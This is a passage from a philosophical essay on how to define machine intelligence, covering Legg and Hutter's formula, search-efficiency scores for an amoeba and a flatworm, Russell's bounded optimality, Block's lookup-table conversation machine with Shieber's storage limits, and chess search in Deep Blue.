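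An agent that pursued some other goal in every environment would score low on Υ however well it reasoned. The lowest scores might even require great skill, because an agent has to know where the rewards are to miss them more reliably than chance. Legg and Hutter say that an agent that acts at random has the lowest intelligence, except for agents that are "actively trying to perform badly".

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) accepts that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but sets this aside because its intelligence would have no observable consequences. That may be a reasonable way to dismiss Dmytry's bricks, but it doesn't help with an agent that has its own objective, which could have very large consequences. A defender could instead score the agent by what it would earn if it wanted the reward, as we credited the woman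 at dinner with her French. But then the formula would measure capacities, and we would have to specify a motive inside the agent, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ngo replied to Linch that the formula makes the goal part of the environment. He added that the agent's body is part of the environment too, since the agent only sends instructions to it. This answers Chen's puzzle about a man inside a very strong, fast robot. The man can solve more problems than before, but he hasn't become more intelligent. On Ngo's reading, the man has moved to an easier environment.

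Linch then asked whether being smarter could ever make an agent worse off, apart from bad luck. Ngo said that it could in particular environments, for instance if "Omega penalises all smart agents". (Omega is the traditional name for an all-knowing being in philosophers' thought experiments.) Legg and Hutter's environments receive only the agent's actions, so Omega couldn't penalise the reasoning itself. It could set an exam and penalise good answers, but an agent that had the chance to learn this would fail the exam on purpose.

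By Legg and Hutter's definition, extra intelligence can't be harmful on average across all environments, because whatever lowers the average reward lowers the intelligence. Linch found this unsatisfactory. If we gave a program more computing power and it did worse overall, we would have to call it less intelligent, even if its reasoning had become more sophisticated. Ngo answered that either somebody had picked the environments to get that result, in which case we should use a wider set, or the extra power had led the program to think badly, in which case he was willing to call it less intelligent.

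Linch agreed that Omega is too contrived to matter much, and so is a world in which the future never resembles the past. That seems a good defence of the formula as a practical measure. It is a weaker defence of the formula as a definition, because a single counterexample can refute a definition, and nobody dismisses Block's Martians for being unlikely.

Linch also had a less contrived case, in which people trust you more if you can prove that you are less clever. Suppose a merchant hires only couriers who can't read, so that his letters stay private. A courier who learns to read loses the job unless he hides it convincingly. The formula counts reading as a handicap in this environment, though we would normally say that the courier gained an ability and lost his job because of it. Linch wanted a definition that leaves open whether intelligence helps an agent succeed, so that we can investigate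 the question.

By the end they largely agreed. Ngo thought that defining intelligence by behaviour had been a good move when researchers were more reluctant to discuss very intelligent machines, but that a definition in terms of planning, abstraction and other cognitive processes would now be better. He would prefer such a definition even if it ranked every possible agent in the same order as the behavioural one, because it would give more insight. That is a reason to study what is inside an agent, but if the two rankings were identical, it wouldn't show that the behavioural one was wrong.

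### An amoeba, a flatworm and a blind searcher

Whereas Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out, Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence by it. They apply Newell and Simon's idea of averting the explosion of search to organisms without much of a brain, or any. They describe a problem by listing the states the organism can be in, the moves between states and what they cost, the moves that are physically impossible, how good each state is, and how far ahead the organism can look. Then they imagine a blind searcher that wanders at random through the same states, using the same moves at the same cost:

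search efficiency = log₁₀ (cost of the blind search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

They also call this *K*, but it is unrelated to Legg and Hutter's *K*. A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means a tenfold increase in efficiency. But optimization power depends on how good an outcome is, not on the resources used to reach it.

One of their examples is an amoeba that crawls towards food about a tenth of a millimetre away, or ten times its own length, by following a chemical trail. For a random walk, they estimate the time as the distance squared divided by a number that describes how fast the cell spreads out when it wanders. Researchers who tracked single cells put this number at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. The distance is 100 micrometres, so the blind search takes between

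- 100² ÷ 40 = 250 minutes, or 15,000 seconds, and
- 100² ÷ 30 ≈ 333 minutes, or 20,000 seconds.

The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient as blind search and gives it a score of 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for random walks, which Chis-Ciure and Levin mention, halves the blind time but lowers the score only to about 1.9 or 2.0.

Their other example is a flatworm in water containing barium chloride, which destroys its head within about three days. By day 37 the worm has grown a new head that tolerates the barium. In these new heads, about 2,700 genes are more or less active than usual, roughly 2% of the total. To estimate the cost of a blind search, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needs to change just ten of these genes together:

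1. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes out of 2,700.
2. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells. If each tries one combination every 30 hours, it takes 5.6 × 10²² rounds to try them all, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
3. The worm needs 37 days, or about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
4. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so the score is about 21.

This score is remarkable, but it depends heavily on the assumption that ten genes are needed. If five were enough, there would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ combinations and the score would fall from 21 to less than 9. It would also fall if many different combinations worked, or if changing one useful gene already helped a little, because then even a fairly mindless process could succeed by keeping each improvement, as natural selection does.

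Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that the score is only as reliable as the choice of blind searcher. They call their assumptions conservative, partly because the worm has many more than 2,700 genes to choose from. Using the smaller number does lower their estimate, but requiring ten changes at once raises it a lot. The amoeba's score is more reliable because it is based on measurements of how real amoebas move.

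### Does the score measure search?

The formula uses the organism's cost, which in both examples is the time it took. A researcher with a stopwatch could measure this without knowing what happened inside the organism. The formula therefore can't show whether the amoeba compared several directions, followed one chemical signal or did something else.

Some things that don't search at all also score well. Random jiggling moves a magnetic bead a thousandth of a millimetre across through water nearly as fast as the wandering amoeba. If a magnet pulled the bead a tenth of a millimetre in 100 seconds, it would score about 2.4, slightly more than the amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the bead has no goal. They accept William James's test of varying the means to an end, which the bead would fail, like the bubble in the jar. But that requirement comes from James, not from their formula,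 which we can apply only after deciding that something has a problem to solve.

The two navigation devices, the planner and the list, may score the same if we count the time until the driver sees a route. If we count computing steps, the list may well score higher because it doesn't search. So a measure of the time or computation saved by avoiding search can't also measure how much search takes place.

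Still, the formula that compares search with chance is useful for deciding what kind of efficiency matters. Suppose the rat with human abilities uses a tenth as much energy for each mental step as we do. A blind search with the rat's brain would also use a tenth as much energy, so the ratio between blind search and the rat's own search would be the same as ours. The rat therefore scores no higher for having more efficient hardware, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted. But as the teacher wanted, a student who solves the equation in three steps scores higher than one who tries fifty numbers.

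Chis-Ciure and Levin also think that cells and tissues use an internal model to evaluate options. Their best evidence for something like a stored plan comes from another flatworm experiment, in which researchers used a drug to change the pattern of electrical voltages in a worm's body. The worm still looked normal, with one head, but when they cut it, the middle piece grew a head at each end, and it did so again in later rounds of cutting. So two worms can look the same but hold different instructions for future growth. This is good evidence that the body stores a target shape, but it doesn't show that the tissue compares possible shapes and chooses one. The evidence also comes from intervening inside the worms, not from Chis-Ciure and Levin's efficiency scores.

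### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook with the four approaches to AI, wrote *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) with Subramanian. The paper takes an agent's thinking time into account without examining its internal computation. They write of an agent, "What counts in the first instance is what it does". But they assume that the world keeps changing while the agent thinks, so the time it takes affects its results.

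In a chess tournament, for example, a program could in principle look at every continuation to the end of the game and find the best move. It would lose on time long before it finished. A perfect rule for choosing moves exists on paper, but no real computer can follow it quickly enough. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program and not for the best move:

bounded-optimal program = whichever program *l*, of all those that machine *M* can run, has the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

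Here *V* is the average value of what happens when machine *M* runs the program in the environments **E**. If the program takes too long to compute, the machine acts late and *V* goes down. At least one program always has the highest *V*, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds about 67 million bits, so it has 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. Russell said in a 2017 interview, *Defining Intelligence*, that he wanted a definition that "would necessarily have a solution".

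They work out the details for a machine that sorts letters. It has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it can use any of three procedures, with the qualities and running times from one of their examples, and that we can also buy a machine that is twice as fast:

| Procedure | Quality of the result | Time on the slow machine | Time on the fast machine |
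|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Careful | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program is the best procedure that finishes in time. If a letter arrives every 4 seconds, the best procedure is the careful one on the fast machine and the quick one on the slow machine, where the careful one would jam the sorter. If the next letter could come at any moment in the next ten seconds, the careful procedure on the slow machine would finish in time only 30% of the time, for a value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium procedure would finish in time half the time, for a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it is the better choice.

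This definition partly joins the two views. We choose a program, which is inside the system, for the behaviour it produces on a particular machine. Wasted computation counts against the program only if it makes the behaviour worse. The definition doesn't need a rule for weighing memory, energy and time against one another. It also closes a gap in Legg and Hutter's formula, which lets an agent think for a thousand years without penalty.

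It also allows for search without requiring it. On a small navigation device, the list of routes won't fit, so the planner may be the best program. On a device with plenty of memory, the list may be better because it answers sooner. Russell would judge the planner's steps in the same way. In the interview he describes a system that does whichever computations are expected to improve its decision fastest. A chess player, for example, doesn't work out how to punish a stupid reply that the opponent won't make.

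Bounded optimality is still an external view of what intelligence is, though. Two programs that take the same actions at the same times on the same machine have the same value, however differently they work. In the interview, Russell calls intelligence "the ability to act successfully" and says that thinking serves this purpose.

Bounded optimality by itself also doesn't measure how intelligent a system is, because it compares each program only with others that could run on the same machine. A simple thermostat's rule for switching the heat on and off may be optimal by this standard, since its circuit can do very little, while Deep Blue's program was almost certainly not the best one its hardware could run.

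## A machine that converses by looking up stored answers

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to any two agents that act alike, so a single unintelligent machine that acted just like an intelligent one would refute it as a definition of intelligence. Block's candidate, originally proposed as an objection to the Turing test, is a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a list.

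### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with one about a parlour game. In the game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He didn't want to settle the original question by the everyday meaning of its words, because that would amount to holding an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

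The interrogator may ask about anything. In one of Turing's examples, the machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the interrogator asks whether a spring day would do as well. The machine says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests that a winter's day would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one.

In an introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland disputes the common claim that Turing was defining intelligence. He notes that Turing called the game a "criterion" and pointed out that a thinking machine might fail it. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine that thought differently from people might give itself away too. Failing the game therefore shows little, which leaves only the claim that anything that passes it thinks.

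Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy attacked this claim in 1956, in a passage that Copeland quotes. They saw the appeal of a test based only on behaviour, but argued that a machine could in principle pass it by looking up responses in a "dictionary". The dictionary would hold a response to every possible input, where the input includes everything said so far. Such a machine wouldn't fit our ordinary idea of thinking.

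### Aunt Bertha

Block worked this remark up into a full argument. His target is the capacity version of the external view. He even grants its defenders that they can define "sensible" without mentioning minds, which he calls an enormous concession. Then he describes how to build the machine:

1. Take every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because a typist can produce only so many different strings of letters in that time.
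2. Keep the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A large team with "a very large grant" does the sorting. To keep the replies consistent, the team imitates one person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a keyboard to answer silly questions.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence.
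4. When the judge types another, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It carries on like this for the hour.

The machine matches the whole conversation so far, not just the last remark, so it never seems to forget anything. Suppose the judge says his name is Pradeep and asks for it twenty minutes later. The machine answers correctly without keeping a separate record of his name, because every stored string that begins with that introduction has "Pradeep" in the reply to the later question. It has other strings for judges called Fred or Michio.

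Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although it has the conversational ability that was supposed to be intelligence. He credits the cleverness of its answers to the people who wrote them.

Block doesn't think the same is true of every computer program. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its solutions are its own, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents had a lot to do with it. But if the list machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. A two-way radio also passes on someone else's wit, but the person at the other end has to hear the question. The list machine's programmers may all have died before the judge asks anything, so the capacity to answer is in the machine.

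Block still counts his Martians as intelligent. They might translate everything into a logical language before they reason, while we reason directly with English sentences, but he thinks an engineer might choose either method. He excludes only very simple processing that depends on an enormous memory. He thinks intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but says he wishes he could be more specific.

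### The man who played two grandmasters

One objection is that we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do, so Block is just giving the word a new meaning. He answers with a chess story that a colleague told him was true. A man plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster to move, plays the same move against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the man either draws both games or wins one and loses one. You think he is a genius until you learn how he does it. Block argues that we already discount a performance when we find that it echoes somebody else's intelligence, so he hasn't changed what the word means.

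The story works as a reply to that objection, but it gives less support to the claim that a capacity isn't enough. Unlike the list machine, the man needs a second grandmaster. If one of the grandmasters goes home, the man can't play, so he never had the capacity to play well, and a defender of the external view can also deny that he is a genius.

Block thinks the list machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because it echoes replies that people thought of. In a footnote, he says that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and nobody had ever thought of the replies. So the argument rests on a judgment that finding the right row in a list isn't thinking, however good the reply in it is. Most people who hear about the machine share this judgment.

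Block also extends the machine beyond conversation. He imagines Martians who see the world as a grid of black or white dots, like a newspaper photograph. A grid of 10 by 10 dots has 2 to the power of 100 possible pictures, or about 10³⁰. That number is huge but finite, and so is the number of possible sequences of pictures in an hour. Programmers could in principle list every sequence, with a movement for each, and so build a robot that acted like a Martian in every situation. Requiring more than conversation therefore doesn't answer his objection to the external view.

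### The size of the list

The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation has room for 100. The number of strings is then

10¹⁵ multiplied by itself 100 times = 10^(15 × 100) = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block describes a smaller machine that stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences create new branches, so the tree holds about 10^(15 × 50) = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Even if the judge had to choose each sentence from a list of 1,000, the tree would need 10¹⁵⁰ replies. Both numbers far exceed the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

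The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks Block's figure is much too low. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and estimates that this allows about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks at each turn. He puts the whole tree at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (Fifty turns at his own figure would actually give more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, though it hardly matters by then.)

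Block replies that the list's size is irrelevant, because his machine only has to be logically possible. If a bachelor is defined as an unmarried man, a married bachelor in any possible universe would refute the definition. Similarly, if intelligence is defined as the capacity for sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would refute the definition, even if the machine could exist only in a universe with room for the list.

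That is right about definitions, which is why Block's machine bears on the constitutive question. But Copeland defends a weaker claim. He replies to Shannon and McCarthy that Turing needed his principle to hold only in the actual world, where no such list can exist. Turing may have thought this way himself. When the mathematician Max Newman remarked that a machine could find the best chess move by analysing every possible game, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years, Turing answered that the time factor was where "all the real technical difficulty" lay.

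Block anticipates a retreat to the claim that the link between sensible replies and intelligence is a law of psychology, not a matter of meaning. He asks us to imagine a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so that creatures the size of electrons could write out the strings and store them in a space no bigger than a head. Such a region might break our laws of physics, but people with ordinary human psychology could live beside it. He concludes that the link isn't a law of psychology either.

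This argument is ingenious, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that, in our universe, a machine that passes the test is very probably intelligent. What counts as evidence often depends on how the world happens to be. Smoke is good evidence of fire even though we can imagine a planet where smoke seeps out of cold rocks.

### How long a list could last

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block is right as a matter of logic. He then asks how confident a judge could be that a machine that passed the test isn't using a list of stored answers.

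The judge has seen only a few conversations, and a machine that happened to have exactly those in store would need hardly any memory. So the first step is to get from the sample to a general capacity. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts hit red, the red area is unlikely to be less than half the board. Suppose a judge tries *k* conversations, chosen at random from all the possible ones, and the machine does well in at least three quarters of them. If it could in fact handle less than half of all conversations, the chance of such a good result would be below

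e^(−*k*/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Real judges don't choose their remarks at random, but Shieber thinks a judge who adapts the questions to earlier answers could do better.

The second step is to work out how much memory a list would need to cover half of all conversations. Written English carries about one bit of information per character, because people can often guess the next letter. Each extra character therefore roughly doubles the number of conversations, and so the length of the list. Shieber assumes that the smallest volume in physics could hold one bit, so the universe could hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and he rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2 to the power of 664, a list that size could cover half of all conversations only up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

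Even a large error in the estimate would make little difference. If the universe could store ten times as much, the list could cover conversations about three characters longer. If Shieber's figure were too small by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the list could cover about four minutes of conversation.

A store the size of the universe would also be useless, because a reply from the far end would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, adds this constraint and gets shorter times:

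| What the machine may use | Longest conversation it could cover |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, with replies that arrive instantly | about 37 seconds |
| The same density of storage, but signals must arrive before the test ends | about 27 seconds |
| As above, with storage limited by surface area | about 18 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | about 6 seconds |

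Research on quantum gravity suggests that the most information a region can hold depends on the area of its boundary. Shieber uses this limit against Block's tiny scribes. If the limit is correct, dividing matter more finely doesn't make room for a longer list.

A judge who has talked to a machine for an hour, on any topic and with no tricks in the setup, can be practically certain that it isn't just looking up replies in a complete list. Shieber says this removes only Block's objection to the test. A machine might still pass in some other way that falls short of intelligence.

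Block suggests a hybrid with a fairly small tree of stored answers and a bag of tricks like those in Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott scorns this idea. He grants that a programmer could save an enormous number of branches by giving the machine a slot for the judge's name and filling it with "Pradeep" or "Fred" when needed, but a few tricks like this barely reduce a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. To find enough of them, he argues, the programmer would have to work out how people represent knowledge and follow a topic, and by then it would no longer be obvious that the machine was stupid. That seems a fair reply to the vague idea that a slightly better bag of tricks would do, but it doesn't prove that every program small enough to exist would have to be intelligent.

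Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that some possible computer program could pass the Turing test. Even if a person needed as many as 10²⁰ bits of conversation to be satisfied that another is conscious, the list of possible conversations would be finite, so a program could in principle store all the replies it needs. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass therefore has to claim that they would need an impossible amount of time or memory, or an impossibly long program. Aaronson says there is little hope of proving this at present.

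He also reports a reply to John Searle, who holds that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. Searle's critics argue that we find this plausible because we picture something like the giant list. If we picture a compact and efficient program instead, we have to explain how it manages with so little memory, and the natural explanation is that it contains abstract concepts and ways of learning and reasoning. This is reasonable as a claim about evidence. Some people go further and hold that the compact program would have a mind *because* it was compact, while a list with the same replies would have none. Aaronson, who studies computational resources such as memory, says that this view flatters his pride but that he is reluctant to take a position on it.

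### The explosion of search

The stronger claim has a history in AI. Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. A researcher who agrees with them can amend the definition that Block attacked, so that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies in a way that averts the explosion. Daniel Dennett raised this objection at a conference in 1978 and told Block that he accepted the amended definition.

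Block's first answer is that adopting the amendment means accepting his view. Under the amendment, two machines could give the same replies to everything, yet only one would be intelligent because of how it produced them. This is the internal view, even if the condition on internal processing is small.

Someone who defines intelligence by its external effects can't add a condition on memory, although they can still treat memory as evidence. In practice, a machine's size would be visible from outside, because nobody could overlook a list larger than the galaxy. But a definition also has to cover a universe where the list fits into a head, and there we would have to open the head to check. Yudkowsky's definition has this problem because it divides success by memory.

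Block then asks what "avert" means, and offers a dilemma.

Perhaps it means postponing the explosion for long enough. A method may need resources that multiply with every step and still be good enough for short tasks. Someone with five errands to run can compare all 120 orders, though they couldn't do that with twenty. But if postponing is enough, the list machine may qualify, because it also works for conversations short enough for the memory available.

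If the definition instead requires a system to avoid such methods altogether, it may exclude us. Block says that, for all anyone knows, human minds also rely on methods that would lead to a combinatorial explosion if the tasks were longer.

Shieber's figures greatly weaken the first half of this dilemma, since a plain list that fits in our universe could cover less than a minute of talk, which is too short to count as a conversation. But the definition then makes intelligence depend on how much storage the universe provides. The same list would be unintelligent here and intelligent in a universe with more storage, although it would work the same way in both.

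As for the second half, the definition needn't forbid explosive methods for every task. Shieber points out that the list machine's storage explodes but its search time doesn't, so he rewrites the condition to require that the system be able to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. People who plan their errands by comparing every possible order can still meet that condition when they talk. Block could say that human conversation might need exponential storage too, but he gives no evidence that it does.

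He also complains that the condition is ad hoc, and that whoever adds it will have to add another for the next counterexample. Shieber disagrees. He thinks the condition only makes precise our original objection to the list, that the system has memorized its replies.

Block's next counterexample is a computer that works out the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot's fingers as yours would have moved. Unlike the list of stored answers, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, this machine needs only twice as much calculation for an hour as for half an hour. Block suggests that when you would be doing philosophy, the machine is only calculating where particles go. Few people find this as obvious as his claim that the list machine has the intelligence of a toaster. The particles include those in your brain, so the calculation follows everything your brain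 does when you think. In 2002 Block told Shieber that his own similar claim, about a robot that works from a description of your psychology, went too far. The list of stored answers is therefore a much better counterexample than the machines he added to it.

### Demanding compression

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) propose adding a requirement to the test. As Legg and Hutter describe it, an agent should also have a compressed representation of the subject it is talking about, which rules out a list of stored answers.

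Arithmetic shows why compression might matter. A list of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. The rules for long multiplication fit on one page and give the same answers. They also work for four-digit numbers, which aren't on the list. If a system with a short description gives many right answers, it probably captures some pattern in them and will probably do well on new questions.

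If the compactness requirement is part of a test, it answers the evidential question, because passing and being compact are together better evidence of intelligence than passing alone. If it is part of a definition, it is a condition on the system's internal workings, and Block can welcome it as he welcomed Dennett's. Dowe and Hajek seem to have acknowledged this, since they called a later version of their proposal "non-behavioural". And if Shieber is right, judges needn't check for compression separately, because nothing in our universe could store a complete list of answers for a conversation of more than a minute.

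The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) proposes the simpler rule of limiting the machine's memory to at most about ten times a human's. Both proposals work even if physicists are wrong about how much information the universe can hold. But a strict limit on memory might also exclude something that thinks very well and remembers a great deal.

### Accepting the machine as intelligent

Legg and Hutter's formula allows an agent to be an enormous table, and they hold that such a table is intelligent if it performs well enough. They observe that Block's objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour, as most intelligence tests do.

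The machine that imitates Aunt Bertha isn't much of a problem for people who judge intelligence by its effects. It can only chat, and only for an hour, so it would get a low score for the same reason as Deep Blue. The robot with a movement listed for every situation is a harder case, because it would score as highly as whatever it imitated until its list ran out. By their standard, it would be equally intelligent for that long.

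They can explain why this sounds wrong. Efficiency isn't part of their definition, but they think AI research should aim for the most intelligence from the least computation. By that standard the table is about the worst design possible, and perhaps people mistake their disgust at the waste for a judgment that the machine is stupid. This probably explains only some of the reaction. Storage is plentiful in the universe Block imagines, so the table wastes little there, and it still seems odd to say that it thinks.

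Shieber illustrates the disagreement by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold to get out of school, because a cold has a hidden cause. But if he talks to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he is only pretending to be fluent. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence like fluency, while Block treats it more like a cold. Block could also question the Italian example. He mentions that a person with a perfect memory could learn a list of Chinese replies without understanding any Chinese. Anyone who thinks that a person who memorized such a list in Italian would not be fluent already believes that fluency requires more than the right replies.

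McDermott also entertains the idea that the table is intelligent, but for a different reason. Suppose scientists one day write a program that models a human mind and converses as people do. An engineer could run it in advance on every possible conversation, store the replies and throw the program away. Programmers often store results like this to save time. McDermott argues that the table would be an "optimized" version of the program, and that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the original. He thinks we go wrong by considering the trivial routine that finds the row instead of the whole table.

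McDermott's argument is weakest in the step from the program to the table. The planner could have compiled the other navigation device's list of routes, in which case all the routes would have been compared before the driver got in. Someone who holds the internal view will say that the engineer kept only the results of the thinking. The argument persuades only people who already believe that a system remains intelligent after any change that leaves its answers the same.

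The engineer could store the replies for only the first minute, or the first two, or the first fifty-nine, and let the program work out the rest. If the program is intelligent and the full table isn't, does the system gradually lose its intelligence as more replies are stored, or is it intelligent only during the minutes when it works out its replies? The second answer seems better. People also say some things by rote and think about others, and we don't conclude that they have no intelligence. But a judge at the keyboard couldn't tell which replies were stored and which were worked out.

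### Finding fault with its conversation

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism, and we can say with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside". His answer to the constitutive question is bolder than Legg and Hutter's because it keeps both the external view and the common judgment that the machine is stupid.

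Its success depends on whether something is wrong with the way the machine talks. There are at least three places to look.

The machine can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished the list. Block replies that an intelligent person may not know about current events either, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has been away for twenty-five years. That would explain why the machine doesn't know the news, but Crusoe can learn the news if you tell him. The machine can seem to learn it too, because its stored strings cover whatever you might tell it.

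McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the list also has to include pauses. A judge could also type the same line twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. The list would then have to cover every rhythm in which every remark could arrive. McDermott avoids this requirement by having the machine receive each remark all at once.

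A final objection is that the machine stops after an hour, while an intelligent person could stay a little longer if asked. Block answers that his programmers could have made a list for any length of time, and that people run out eventually too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. He "cheerfully" agrees that people stop only because they die or fill up their memories, and that they could go on for ever if those obstacles were removed. But to say which obstacles to remove, you have to distinguish the part of a person that handles language from memory, motives and boredom, and a behaviourist isn't supposed to talk about parts of the mind.

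In all three cases Block can repair the machine with a longer list, though every list is finite. So it is hard to see how Ben-Yami could find a fault in the replies that isn't also a gap in the list. Such a fault would mean that the machine lacks the capacity Block says it has, and so is no longer a counterexample. If there is no such fault, anyone who calls the machine unintelligent has to point to something other than its replies.

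## Chess programs that search and chess programs that do not

Block's list machine never compares one possible reply with another, so someone might argue that it is unintelligent because it doesn't search. Chess is a good place to test this argument because some programs search billions of positions before each move, others do hardly any explicitly programmed search, and we can measure how well they all play.

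In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, Newell and Simon proposed the "Heuristic Search Hypothesis", which holds that computers and people solve problems by search guided by rules of thumb, or heuristics. They offered this as an empirical claim, not a definition. In chess, one of their examples, checkmate is easy to recognize, but nobody has a method that produces winning moves directly, so players have to generate moves and judge them by approximate and often wrong measures.

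### How a program looks ahead

Suppose White can either capture a pawn with the queen or retreat a knight. The program tries each move on an internal copy of the board, then tries Black's replies, and so builds a tree of possible continuations. At the end of each branch it applies an evaluation, a formula that scores the position. A crude one just counts pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9:

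| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| Knight retreats | King moves | 0 |
| Knight retreats | Bishop takes pawn | −1 |
| Queen takes pawn | King moves | +1 |
| Queen takes pawn | Rook takes queen | 1 − 9 = −8 |

The program scores each of White's moves by the Black reply that is worst for White. The retreat scores −1 and the capture −8, so the program retreats the knight.

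The program can also skip some positions. Once it has scored the retreat at −1 and found the reply to the capture that wins the queen, it doesn't need to examine Black's other replies to the capture. They can't make the capture better for White, because Black can always take the queen. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the score of the best move.

A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so looking six turns ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. If the program happens to examine moves in the best possible order, pruning reduces this to 2 × 30³ − 1 = 53,999. The number still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead, so Block could ask whether pruning avoids the combinatorial explosion or only postpones it.

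### Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second.

*So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a column written after the match, grants that the program was skilfully made but argues that its makers had always gone to extraordinary lengths to exploit speed. Chiptest, its 1980s ancestor, already had a custom move-generating chip and could evaluate 50,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was about 4,000 times as fast. That speedup would let a program look only two or three turns further ahead without pruning, and about five with perfect pruning.

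Many people concluded that Deep Blue had won by brute force and wasn't intelligent. Kasparov later compared its intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. This judgement counts against the view that search is enough for intelligence, because Deep Blue did more searching than any person ever has. Its programmers had written the search themselves, so nobody had to infer it from the machine's behaviour.

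Newell and Simon reported that the strongest human players seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while the chess programs of their day sometimes explored a million. They also asked whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. One way to find out is to try every arrangement. Another is to notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. Both methods show that the dominoes can't cover the board, but we give much more credit to the person who noticed the colours.

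By this standard, a system deserves credit for the information that makes a large search unnecessary. Newell and Simon add that if a problem's solutions were scattered at random, no system could search for them more intelligently than another, though one might be luckier. Deep Blue used such information in its evaluation and pruning, but it needed vastly more search than Kasparov to play about as well.

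They had also warned against relying on fast computers to make up for unselective search, and thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. Deep Blue proved them wrong about chess. Whether it was also intelligent depends on whether playing like a world champion is enough for intelligence, and the external and internal views differ on that.

One could accept that Deep Blue was intelligent at chess. People may have been reluctant to do so partly because it could do nothing else, but that objection is about its range, not how it chose its moves. Learning how it worked may also have made them reluctant, as with the man who played two grandmasters against each other, but unlike him, Deep Blue worked out its own moves. Anyone who still says it wasn't intelligent has to give up the claim that search is enough and say what kind of search is needed.

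### Grandmaster chess without a search program

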